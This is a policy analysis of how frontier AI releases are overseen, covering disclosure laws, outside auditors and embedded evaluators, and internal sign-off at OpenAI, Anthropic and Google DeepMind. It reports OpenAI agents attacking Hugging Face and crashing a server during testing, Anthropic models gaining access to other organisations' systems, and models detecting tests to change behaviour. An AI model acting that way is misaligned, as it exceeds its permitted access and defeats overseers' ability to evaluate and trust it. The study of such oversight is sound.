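All these duties produce information about developers. Outsiders also need a record of the judgements made by the government bodies that test models. Without one, they can't tell whether those bodies missed a dangerous model, delayed a safe one or treated companies unequally.

CAISI stopped publishing its assessments of particular models, possibly because the administration told it to. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) wrote that the administration had "reportedly" given the centre this instruction days after Trump signed the June order. De Mooy was repeating a second-hand claim, so the instruction is less certain than the fact that CAISI stopped publishing.

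De Mooy proposes that the government publish yearly statistics on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. Congress would get an unclassified summary, and the public would get prompt notice, with reasons, whenever a review led to a restriction. Specific technical findings could stay secret. Export controls already work roughly this way. The government has published the encryption strengths and chip performance levels that trigger a rule but has kept its assessment methods classified.

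These statistics would be more useful for detecting unfair treatment than mistakes. Suppose officials reviewed 20 models in a year, finished 18 reviews within ten days and took the full 30 days over the other two, both from the same company. Congress could ask why, but the figures would not show whether any of the 20 judgements was right. Someone would have to compare each judgement with what the model later did, and with so few models it might take years for a pattern to emerge.

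A reviewer could also fail to report. De Mooy suggests any failure should trigger a duty to notify Congress or an inspector general, the official who investigates an agency from within. If the failures continued, the reviewer's powers could lapse unless Congress renewed them.

Two bills in Congress would create parts of such a system. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees when it receives a report of a serious incident. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would give developers reporting duties like California's, which CAISI would administer. LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that the bill would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, ten times its present budget.

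### What the duties have produced so far

Companies published safety frameworks before any law required them to. The findings at the start of SB 53 include this fact, and their only criticism is that some developers' reports are inconsistent or lack detail. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* similarly found that the strictest state bills failed and the ones that became law matched what the industry already did. A framework on a company's website in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that SB 53 changed anything. Better evidence would be a company that wanted to stop publishing its framework, or to break its own rules, but held back because of the law.

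The public cannot yet find out how many incidents companies have reported to California, because the reports are exempt from the state's public records law and the first anonymised summary is not due until January 2027. New York's first summary is due a year later.

In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment written a year after SB 53 passed, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) assess how California should carry out the law. They value it mainly as a way to generate evidence for later policy, and call it a "critical first step". They also say that California must strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The last point is hard to dispute because the law defines an incident narrowly. The contributors know the field well but have some stake in it. One has since joined the California office that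 receives reports under the law, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI.

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both published embarrassing facts that SB 53 may not have covered, but they chose what to say and when. OpenAI published its account of the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, and nine days later Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had gained access to other organisations' systems. In September ten representatives from both parties wrote that Congress could not rely on "self-selected public reporting", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*.

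An enforcement case would be more informative, because a court would have to decide what a company's framework required it to do. Only the state's Attorney General can bring such a case under SB 53.

### How a company could comply and change nothing

A company can fill its framework with standard phrases. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored SB 53 against ten principles and concluded that it "merely provides disclosure of intent". The scoring method requires verified compliance, so a disclosure law was always likely to do badly. But the criticism points to a problem with incentives, because SB 53 penalises a company for breaking its own framework. That gives the company's lawyers a reason to replace "we will not release a model that scores above 60" with "we will consider the results carefully".

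New York requires detail, which helps a little, and its office could require more through regulation. Both states also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith, but vague promises are seldom false.

Redaction is a smaller worry. Companies in both states may redact trade secrets and information whose release could endanger security. They must describe and justify what they removed, as far as they can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and keep the full version for five years. An investigator could therefore compare the two versions later, but readers have only the redacted version when deciding whether to trust a new model.

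Reports may also go to people who do nothing with them. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger regulation, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to check compliance. Enforcement depends on press reports, tips from whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions, which makes it a fire alarm in McCubbins and Schwartz's sense. The Assembly committee had backed a requirement for annual outside audits from 2030, but the final law left it out.

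The fines are also small. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of revenue for the smallest company that counts as large under SB 53, and 0.005 percent for a company with revenue of $20 billion. The European maximum for the latter would be $600 million. The state fines apply to each violation, so they could add up, but a company with a valuable launch ahead would probably worry more about publicity than the fines.

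A duty to report gives companies a reason not to look for incidents, and this seems the hardest objection to answer. Suppose better monitoring has a one-in-five chance each year of uncovering an incident, and reporting it would cost the company $50 million in lost business. The duty then adds $10 million to the expected yearly cost of monitoring. A fine for failing to report does not solve this, because California's deadline starts only when the company discovers the incident. Internal-use summaries have the same weakness, because a company has to summarise only the assessments it has made.

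Companies can also fail to notice incidents. The ten representatives pointed out that OpenAI did not know for about a week that its model had hacked Hugging Face. A 48-hour reporting deadline that starts at detection would not have shortened that delay.

One remedy is to require companies to look for problems. SB 53 makes large developers describe how they identify incidents and assess internal use, and then follow what they wrote. The European Code requires this more directly. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, signatories must have processes and staff to track and document relevant information throughout a model's life, including before release.

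Another remedy is to make honest reporting less risky. American pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty from the FAA. In California and New York, confidentiality reduces the risk somewhat, because a company can report an incident to the state without fearing immediate headlines. But the states give up public pressure in return for more candour, because confidentiality also keeps the report from journalists and customers who could punish the company.

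Whistleblowers can partly make up for this. Current and former OpenAI employees complained in a 2024 open letter that AI companies had only "weak obligations" to share what they knew about risks. The Assembly committee quoted the letter when it examined an earlier bill. SB 53 lets employees who work on the risk of critical incidents report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger through catastrophic risk, and it bars the company from retaliating. If an employee shows that the disclosure probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

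Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous complaints. Every quarter, they must share the complaints with directors and senior officers, except that no complaint is shared with anyone it accuses. A board could therefore learn of a problem that the executives in charge of a launch would rather not mention.

These protections have gaps. An engineer whose job has nothing to do with incident risk must rely on California's general whistleblower law. An earlier version of the RAISE Act also protected employees from retaliation, but the final text has no such section.

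Supporters of disclosure can accept much of this criticism and still prefer disclosure to official approval. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that reports let governments build rules around demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones. Brookings values the yearly updates and quarterly summaries because they give regulators continuing feedback rather than a single check. Like Carpenter and Ezell's case for learning from lighter rules, both arguments assume that society can recover from early harms.

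Both also assume that the company knows what its model can do. Rost notes that recent models can detect that they are being tested and change their behaviour, and that access to the model's weights and training logs does not resolve this. The argument rests on one analyst's ratings of six cases, which Rost offers as hypotheses. But if the argument is right, a company could file an honest and complete report on time that was still wrong about the danger, and no employee would know enough to correct it.

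## Can an outside panel or auditor bind the decision-maker?

A duty to report achieves little if no reader can judge the report. A legislature or board can instead have outside experts review the safety evidence. In the weakest arrangement, the experts only advise. In stronger ones, the decision-maker must answer them in writing or get a certificate from them before going ahead. In the strongest, the experts can forbid the release.

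Advice can restrain a company as much as a veto does if the company would lose enough money by ignoring it. The company in the earlier example released any model with less than about a 9 percent chance of being unsafe. Suppose a panel publicly advises against a release, and ignoring the advice would cost the company half as much as a needless delay, mostly in lost customers. The company would then release the model only if its chance of being unsafe was below about 4.6 percent. If ignoring the advice cost as much as the delay, the company would always follow it.

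### Advice that the decision-maker can ignore

The FDA has used advisory committees for decades, and their votes do not bind it. The agency picks outside doctors, statisticians and patient representatives, pays them for their time and screens them for financial conflicts. They read briefing documents from the company and from FDA staff, question both in public, and vote.

Audrey Zhang, Jason Schwartz and Joseph Ross (2019) compared the committees' recommendations from 2008 to 2015 with the FDA's later actions. The FDA departed from 22 percent of the recommendations, and in three-quarters of those cases it was stricter than the committee, so it was more lenient than its advisers only about 5 or 6 percent of the time. These figures don't show how much the advice mattered, because the agency and its advisers look at the same trials and would often agree anyway. The FDA also writes the questions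 for the committees and, for most products, decides whether to call a meeting.

The FDA overrode its advisers in the lenient direction when it approved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug. One large trial had seemed to succeed and another had failed. In November 2020 the agency asked its advisory committee whether the first trial could count as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes. The FDA approved the drug in June 2021 because it cleared amyloid plaques from the brain, and the agency thought this was reasonably likely to help patients. It had not put that ground to the committee. Three committee members resigned. Medicare later restricted coverage mostly to patients in clinical trials, and the manufacturer, Biogen, gave up the drug in 2024. Other institutions could limit the effects of a doubtful drug approval in this way, but they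 would have less chance of doing so with an AI model whose weights anyone could download.

The EU AI Act creates a scientific panel with a similar role. The Commission appoints the experts, who must be independent of AI providers. The panel can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. The Commission may then investigate, but the Act does not oblige it to. The panel can ask the Commission to request information from a provider on its behalf, but it has no right to enter a company, so it may find it hard to gather evidence for an alert about a model that the public has never used.

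The evaluators who now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI see much more. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to give outsiders access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had begun to receive this access.

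METR's team has six members. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, they have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) explains that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it doesn't reveal what was redacted.

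METR got better terms than the companies had first wanted. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish. Anthropic's other outside reviewers still have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report.

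Working inside the company should also help evaluators find problems they would not have known to ask about. When METR (2025) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, its nonpublic evidence consisted of internal documents the company shared, written answers to questions, and interviews with key employees. Any reviewer who works this way depends on asking the right questions.

OpenAI has only partly kept Altman's promise. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo has six people there for four months to test four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any such attempt. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces Apollo's terms. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a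 finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

Critics object mainly to the limits on those conversations. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would discourage the employees with the most to tell. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak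 to other staff, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

None of these evaluators can stop a release, and no law requires either company to respond to them. Before Apollo Research accepted this arrangement with OpenAI, its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if the findings carry little weight in decisions.

### Advice that needs a written answer

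A decision-maker who must give reasons for rejecting advice cannot simply ignore it. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but has no regulatory power. The Transportation Department must respond within 90 days to each recommendation the board addresses to it, and must explain any refusal. Even so, good advice can go unheeded for decades. The board began urging automatic controls to prevent train collisions after a crash in Connecticut in 1969. Congress did not require them on major lines until 2008, after another collision killed 25 people in California.

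The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would apply this method to AI. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, with the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan among its sponsors (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). All large developers would need a yearly outside auditor, and the biggest would also need an "independent verification organisation" (IVO) licensed by a new under secretary in the Commerce Department (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, puts the number of companies in the top group at roughly five.

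| | Yearly auditor | IVO |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months |
| Who chooses the reviewer | The developer | The developer, from licensed organisations |
| Who pays | The developer may pay, but not according to the result | The developer hires the IVO; Commerce would write the conflict-of-interest rules |
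| Question | Has the company followed its safety framework? | Are the framework, governance and safeguards adequate? |
| Frequency | Once a year | At least every six months |
| Access | All information reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents and staff | The same, and the report must describe any limits that the IVO met |
| Company's response | Publish a redacted report within 30 days | Answer in writing within 14 days and publish a redacted report within 30 |

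The yearly auditor answers only a narrow question, so a company with a vague framework could pass easily. The IVO, by contrast, must judge whether the framework itself is good. It sends its report to the company and the government at the same time, so the company can't see the findings first and negotiate over the wording before officials read them. After the company describes how it will make the recommended corrections, the IVO has seven days to say whether the plan is adequate. The company must send that opinion to the under secretary.

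The bill does not itself require the company to make the corrections, although Commerce could write rules that require them in some circumstances. The bill's penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day applies to failures such as denying access, missing a deadline or misleading the government. A company could apparently comply by explaining that it intended to do very little, and then accept the embarrassment of a negative opinion. Because the IVO's reports follow their own schedule, a company could also release a new model between two reports unless the under secretary ordered a special assessment.

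An IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified failed to control catastrophic risk adequately. It could keep the licence by showing that it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer was at fault for not making it. This gives the IVO a reason to list every weakness it can think of, which could bury the serious ones. But an IVO hired by a developer also has a reason to please its client, and it is hard to predict which incentive would be stronger. Lawsuits would add little pressure, because the bill makes licensed IVOs immune from claims over catastrophic harm except where their wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury.

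Some companies think even this goes too far. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a complaint about the "aggressive auditing regime" in the draft that preceded the bill. The House has referred the bill to two committees. It had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Unless it becomes law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

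The IVO's reviews would take time to start. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, Commerce would have until late August to write the licensing rules. Even if it licensed an organisation the same day, existing developers would have until August 2028 to hire one, and the first report might not arrive until early 2029.

### A certificate before going ahead

When the law requires a certificate from the reviewer, a company can't disagree with the reviewer and go ahead anyway. The requirement also gives the company a reason to try to influence the reviewer.

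An airliner can't enter service in the United States until the FAA certifies its design. The FAA has too few engineers to check everything, so the law lets it delegate much of the work to the manufacturer's employees, who act on the agency's behalf. Boeing chose and paid the employees who did this work for the 737 MAX. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, by November 2016, four months before certification, the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to them.

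The MAX had a new program, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a reading from a single sensor. Boeing gave the program more power late in development, and key FAA staff did not learn the full extent of the change. The program repeatedly forced the nose down in both fatal MAX crashes. Investigators for the House transport committee obtained a 2016 Boeing survey of the employees who did checks for the FAA. Of those who responded, 39 percent perceived potential undue pressure and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

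This case shows that an agency can keep the formal power to refuse a certificate while losing the knowledge it needs to use that power. It can't show how often delegation fails, because it is a single case that is widely studied for ending in disaster. The FAA also delegated work during the safest decades in the history of flying. In 2020, Congress kept the delegation system but gave the FAA more control over who may do the checks.

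The evidence is much better on what happens when a company pays its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) ran a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm, which each plant chose and paid. The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system, in which the regulator assigned the auditor at random and a central fund paid a fixed fee. A second team remeasured pollution at some plants to check the auditor's figures. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

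Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59 percent did. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, and the plants under it then polluted less, by about 0.2 standard deviations. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so skill could not explain the difference.

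The experiment made all its changes at once, so it can't show whether random assignment would have worked without the central fund or the second measurements. It is still the strongest evidence on how to organise an outside review, and it counts against letting developers choose their reviewers. The FRONTIER Act would let developers choose, though only among licensed organisations. The bill does include something like the second measurements, because the under secretary could order a new assessment to "reproduce or validate" an earlier finding. On paper, a central fund and random assignment would not be hard to add, since Commerce could collect a fee from each of the five or so largest developers and assign the IVO itself.

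Two California bills from 2025 address parts of the problem. Under SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it, certification was voluntary. Private bodies approved by the state Attorney General would certify developers, who would then have some protection in lawsuits over harm. A company that ignored the certifiers would lose only that protection. The incentive may also work badly, since developers would look for the most lenient certifier. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 would require auditors to enrol with a state agency and let the public report their misconduct to it.

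Illinois has gone further with regular audits. Its legislature passed a frontier model safety bill in the weeks before June 2026, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The bill, SB 315, provides for yearly outside audits from 2028. Like the yearly audit in the FRONTIER Act, these audits follow a fixed schedule, so they are a weaker constraint than a certificate that a company needs for each release.

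Senator Maria Cantwell's plan for independent audits before release comes closer to requiring one. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that her framework of 7 October 2026 would also require developers to give auditors the access they need to assess risks. An audit that a company must pass before release would amount to approval regulation, with private auditors making much of the judgement. Much would depend on details that the MAX and Gujarat cases show to be important, such as who hires the auditor and whether anybody checks the auditor's work.

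### A veto

Under American rules, a hospital that runs a federally funded study on people needs approval from an ethics board, called an institutional review board, and the hospital's management cannot overrule a refusal. A board needs at least five members, including one from outside the institution. But many researchers can choose among boards, including commercial ones that charge for reviews. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reported that it had sent three boards a fictitious study of a risky surgical gel. Two refused it, and the third, a commercial board, approved it. Three boards are too few to estimate how often this happens, but the test shows that a veto may not stop an applicant who can take the same proposal to another reviewer.

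An outside panel's veto can hold back safe models even when the panel uses it honestly. Suppose a developer's review passes 20 percent of unsafe models and blocks 10 percent of safe ones, and the panel makes errors at the same rates but independently of the developer. If both must agree to a release, only 4 percent of unsafe models get out, but 19 percent of safe ones are held back. The gain in safety depends on the two reviews making different mistakes. If the panel relied entirely on the developer's tests and interpreted them the same way, 20 percent of unsafe models would still get out.

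No outside panel can veto the release of frontier models in the United States, and the FRONTIER Act would not give IVOs that power. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary, a member of the president's cabinet, could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use by emergency order, after setting out the facts and reasons in writing. The Secretary would have to consult the under secretary but would not need that official's agreement. The Secretary could also ignore the IVO's referral, but the written warning would be on the record.

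Resident examiners would have an embedded evaluator's knowledge and the state's authority. Supervisors work with large American banks continuously, often on the premises. Anthropic has likened its arrangement with METR to this system, but bank supervision is more independent and has more authority. Bank examiners work for the government, and levies on banks pay for much of the supervision. A bank cannot choose its examiners or end their access, and their agency can order it to change its practices.

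Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) proposed something similar for AI in August. The federal government would set binding standards for each developer's safety framework, and government examiners would check that the developer followed them. Accredited private verifiers would help only later, once there was a "robust market that can resist capture". That order makes sense given Gujarat, where private auditors who depended on their clients had produced false reports for years.

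Bank supervision also shows that examiners can have ample power and fail to use it. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors. The Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that the supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses and had not acted forcefully enough on those they found.

### Are there enough independent people who can judge a model?

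Few people can judge whether a frontier model is safe, and many of them work, have worked, or hope to work for the developers. The rest still need a developer's permission to examine its models properly. An outside reviewer may therefore lack the knowledge to judge a model or depend on its developer, and giving such a reviewer more power would make things worse.

Qualified auditors are in short supply. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory, because they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and would miss whatever they had no time to examine. Krell sells security services and was reacting to an announcement, but his point about the size of the team is hard to dispute. METR and Apollo are also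 among the few organisations with the necessary skills. Both now have teams inside OpenAI, and METR has one inside Anthropic as well. If either misunderstood a type of risk, several companies might receive the same mistaken reassurance.

Outside reviewers can depend on developers in several ways, and financial dependence is probably the easiest to deal with. Anthropic says that its evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it should be able to survive without any one developer's fees. Dependence on developers for access is harder to deal with, because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers, and an organisation that publishes a damaging report may worry about being invited back. The FRONTIER Act would help by creating a legal right of access, but the developer would still choose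 which licensed organisation received it.

One reply to the objection is that reviewers don't have to judge everything. Apollo's four claims at OpenAI are specific enough for a small team to look for evidence against each. A yearly audit of whether a company followed its framework involves reading records and interviewing staff, which ordinary auditors can do. But a company can keep every promise in its framework and still release a dangerous model. An IVO would have to answer a much broader question. The FRONTIER Act defines mitigation as adequate if it makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. As with approval regulation, no existing test yields those probabilities.

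Supporters can also answer that expertise grows with access. Outsiders used to test mostly finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It also points out that many risks depend on how a company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which no test of the model can reveal. Apollo gains work and influence if others accept this argument, but the argument is still persuasive because the attack began during one of OpenAI's own tests.

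But overseeing AI models may be getting harder faster than outsiders can learn to do it. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, who supports mandatory audits, said in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) that more powerful models are harder to oversee because it is harder to understand why they act as they do.

Gujarat gives limited reason for hope on this point. Its auditors already knew how to measure smoke, and better incentives were enough to make them report what they found. The second team could also repeat a measurement and expose a false one. An AI regulator could check a test score, a training record or a claim that monitoring covers all internal use in the same way, but not an estimate that a model has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Random assignment and central payment would make a reviewer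 more willing to report bad news about a model, but the reviewer would still need a test that could find it.

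## Who signs off inside an AI company, and who can overrule them?

No outside reviewer can stop an American company from releasing a frontier model, so the company's own people decide. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published some account of how they do this. At all three, technical staff run the tests and senior managers make the decision. The companies differ more in who can reverse that decision, and in whether those people would hear about a problem in time.

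### OpenAI's chain of decisions

The company behind ChatGPT decides under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in a version from April 2025. It covers models that could give serious help with biological or chemical weapons, with cyberattacks, or with improving AI itself, and it sets a "High" and a "Critical" threshold for each danger. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release. A Critical model needs them during development as well. A release decision has four steps:

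1. Staff test the model and report which thresholds it may have reached and how well the safeguards work.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different departments, judges the reports and recommends what to do.
3. The chief executive, or someone he designates, accepts or rejects the recommendation and decides whether to release the model.
4. The Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, can ask for more information and can halt the release.

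The committee cannot make executives release a model they are holding back, so its power reduces false approvals but not false holds.

It is unclear who now does the first step. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided its work among other teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team.

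Some evidence suggests that the last step works. The committee became independent of management in September 2024, with Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair, as OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Kolter later testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its requests for more data had delayed others, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that criticised OpenAI's restructuring as a loss for the public, quotes this testimony in its September update. The public does not know which models Kolter meant or what worried the committee.

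The same update gives reason to doubt that the committee hears about everything. On 27 June 2026 OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a cyber evaluation, but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, a few days before the agents attacked Hugging Face. Staff made these decisions during testing, with no release under review, so a procedure built around releases might never have brought them to a director. OpenAI has not said whether the committee knew. The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that they had their own staff to oversee the company.

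### What the attorneys general obtained

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a declared public purpose. A nonprofit kept control through a special class of shares that lets it appoint the corporation's directors, although it would own around a quarter of the business, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the change because the nonprofit holds charitable assets. They agreed not to object in return for OpenAI accepting conditions.

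The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the most detailed limits on safety decisions inside an AI company. On safety and security issues, the directors of OpenAI's for-profit corporation may consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests. The Safety and Security Committee remains part of the nonprofit and has a contractual "effective approval right" over what the corporation does about safety and security. It can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair may not sit on the corporation's board but can attend all of its meetings and see the information directors regularly receive, as well as any additional safety information they get.

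The mission-only rule directly addresses the gap between private and public costs. In the earlier example, a director who followed it would have to use a threshold close to society's 1 percent rather than the company's 9 percent. But the mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and a director could argue that OpenAI can't do this if it falls behind its rivals. That argument would make revenue and launch dates relevant again. Not For Private Gain also notes that OpenAI has never published its reading of "safety and security", so outsiders can't tell which decisions the rule covers.

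The agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing, so OpenAI cannot end it alone, which is unusual among the rules in this field. A San Francisco court settles disputes about it. The agreement specifies who may stop a release and what they may consider, but leaves OpenAI to decide how safe a model has to be. OpenAI must notify the Attorney General before any material change to the committee's authority, though the agreement gives him no express veto.

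Independence from the corporation is the weakest part of OpenAI's arrangement. In *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the Delaware Department of Justice announced that within a year the nonprofit would have at least two directors, including the committee's chair, who did not serve on the corporation's board. California required the same. Ten months later the chair, Kolter, was still the only such director, according to Not For Private Gain. OpenAI had meanwhile added two people to both boards, each of whom ran a company that was a significant OpenAI customer. If the nonprofit's board overruled the corporation's, nearly all its members would be reversing a decision of a board they also sit on.

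### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's rulebook is its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it rewrote in February 2026. Its own teams and some outside testers look for dangerous capabilities, and the company describes the results in periodic risk reports. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, judge whether the risks are acceptable. They share their assessment with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Jared Kaplan, who became Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024, is also a co-founder and presumably a large shareholder, so he gains from a successful launch much as Amodei does.

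When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it said the trustees would hold no shares in the company and would gradually gain the right to elect a majority of its directors. The trustees don't vote on releases. If they thought Amodei was releasing dangerous models, they could choose directors who would restrain or replace him, but that would take far longer than a launch. The Trust can therefore influence who makes the decision but has little control over the release of any particular model.

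A large enough supermajority of Anthropic's stockholders can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' agreement. Anthropic described this as a safeguard in case the experiment failed. Zach Stein-Perlman, in the 2024 essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, objected that Anthropic had not published the details that would show how easily investors could use it. The complaint is fair because the Trust is meant to resist investors, and its ability to do so depends on how many of them must agree to override it.

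Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, follows its Frontier Safety Framework, whose third version appeared in September 2025. Developers test whether a model is approaching a "critical capability level", at which it could cause severe harm without further safeguards. If the model reaches one, they write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal governance body must find it adequate before general release. An earlier version of the framework named several councils that might do this. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the laboratory, leads one of them, the AGI Safety Council. The framework gives no outside director a role like Kolter's. The management and board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, are above the councils. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold about half of Alphabet's shareholder votes.

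The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in the table reflect frameworks that these companies issued in 2025.

| Company | Who tests | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Company staff and some outsiders | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a person he designates | The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee |
| Anthropic | Company staff and some outsiders | Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board; the Trust, by electing directors |
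| Google DeepMind | Company staff and some outsiders | Developers, in a safety case | An internal council | Alphabet's management and board |
| Meta | Company staff and some outsiders | Reviewers from several departments | Senior leaders | The board, though Mark Zuckerberg has most of the votes |
| xAI | Company staff, largely with benchmarks | "Risk owners" for particular risks | No named person | No named person |

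A framework can also limit the decision-maker's discretion by prescribing tests. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts nine companies, including all five in the table, whose policies set capability thresholds, and notes that xAI relies more than most on numerical benchmarks. A numerical threshold leaves less room for argument than a panel's judgement, but how strict it is depends on who sets it. Under xAI's 2025 framework, for example, a model met the honesty standard for deployment if it lied on fewer than half of the questions in a benchmark called MASK.

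### A company can rewrite its own rule

The people these frameworks restrict can also change them, which they could not do with a law. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and explain any material change, but it allows changes that weaken the framework. When a rule blocks a launch, an executive can break it, obey it or amend it, and amending it is often the easiest.

Anthropic's policy used to promise that the company would pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that promise. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

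Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose the chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. Kaplan told TIME magazine that a promise to stop alone no longer made sense when competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic replaced the pledge with public safety goals and regular risk reports, and separately set out what it thought the whole industry should do.

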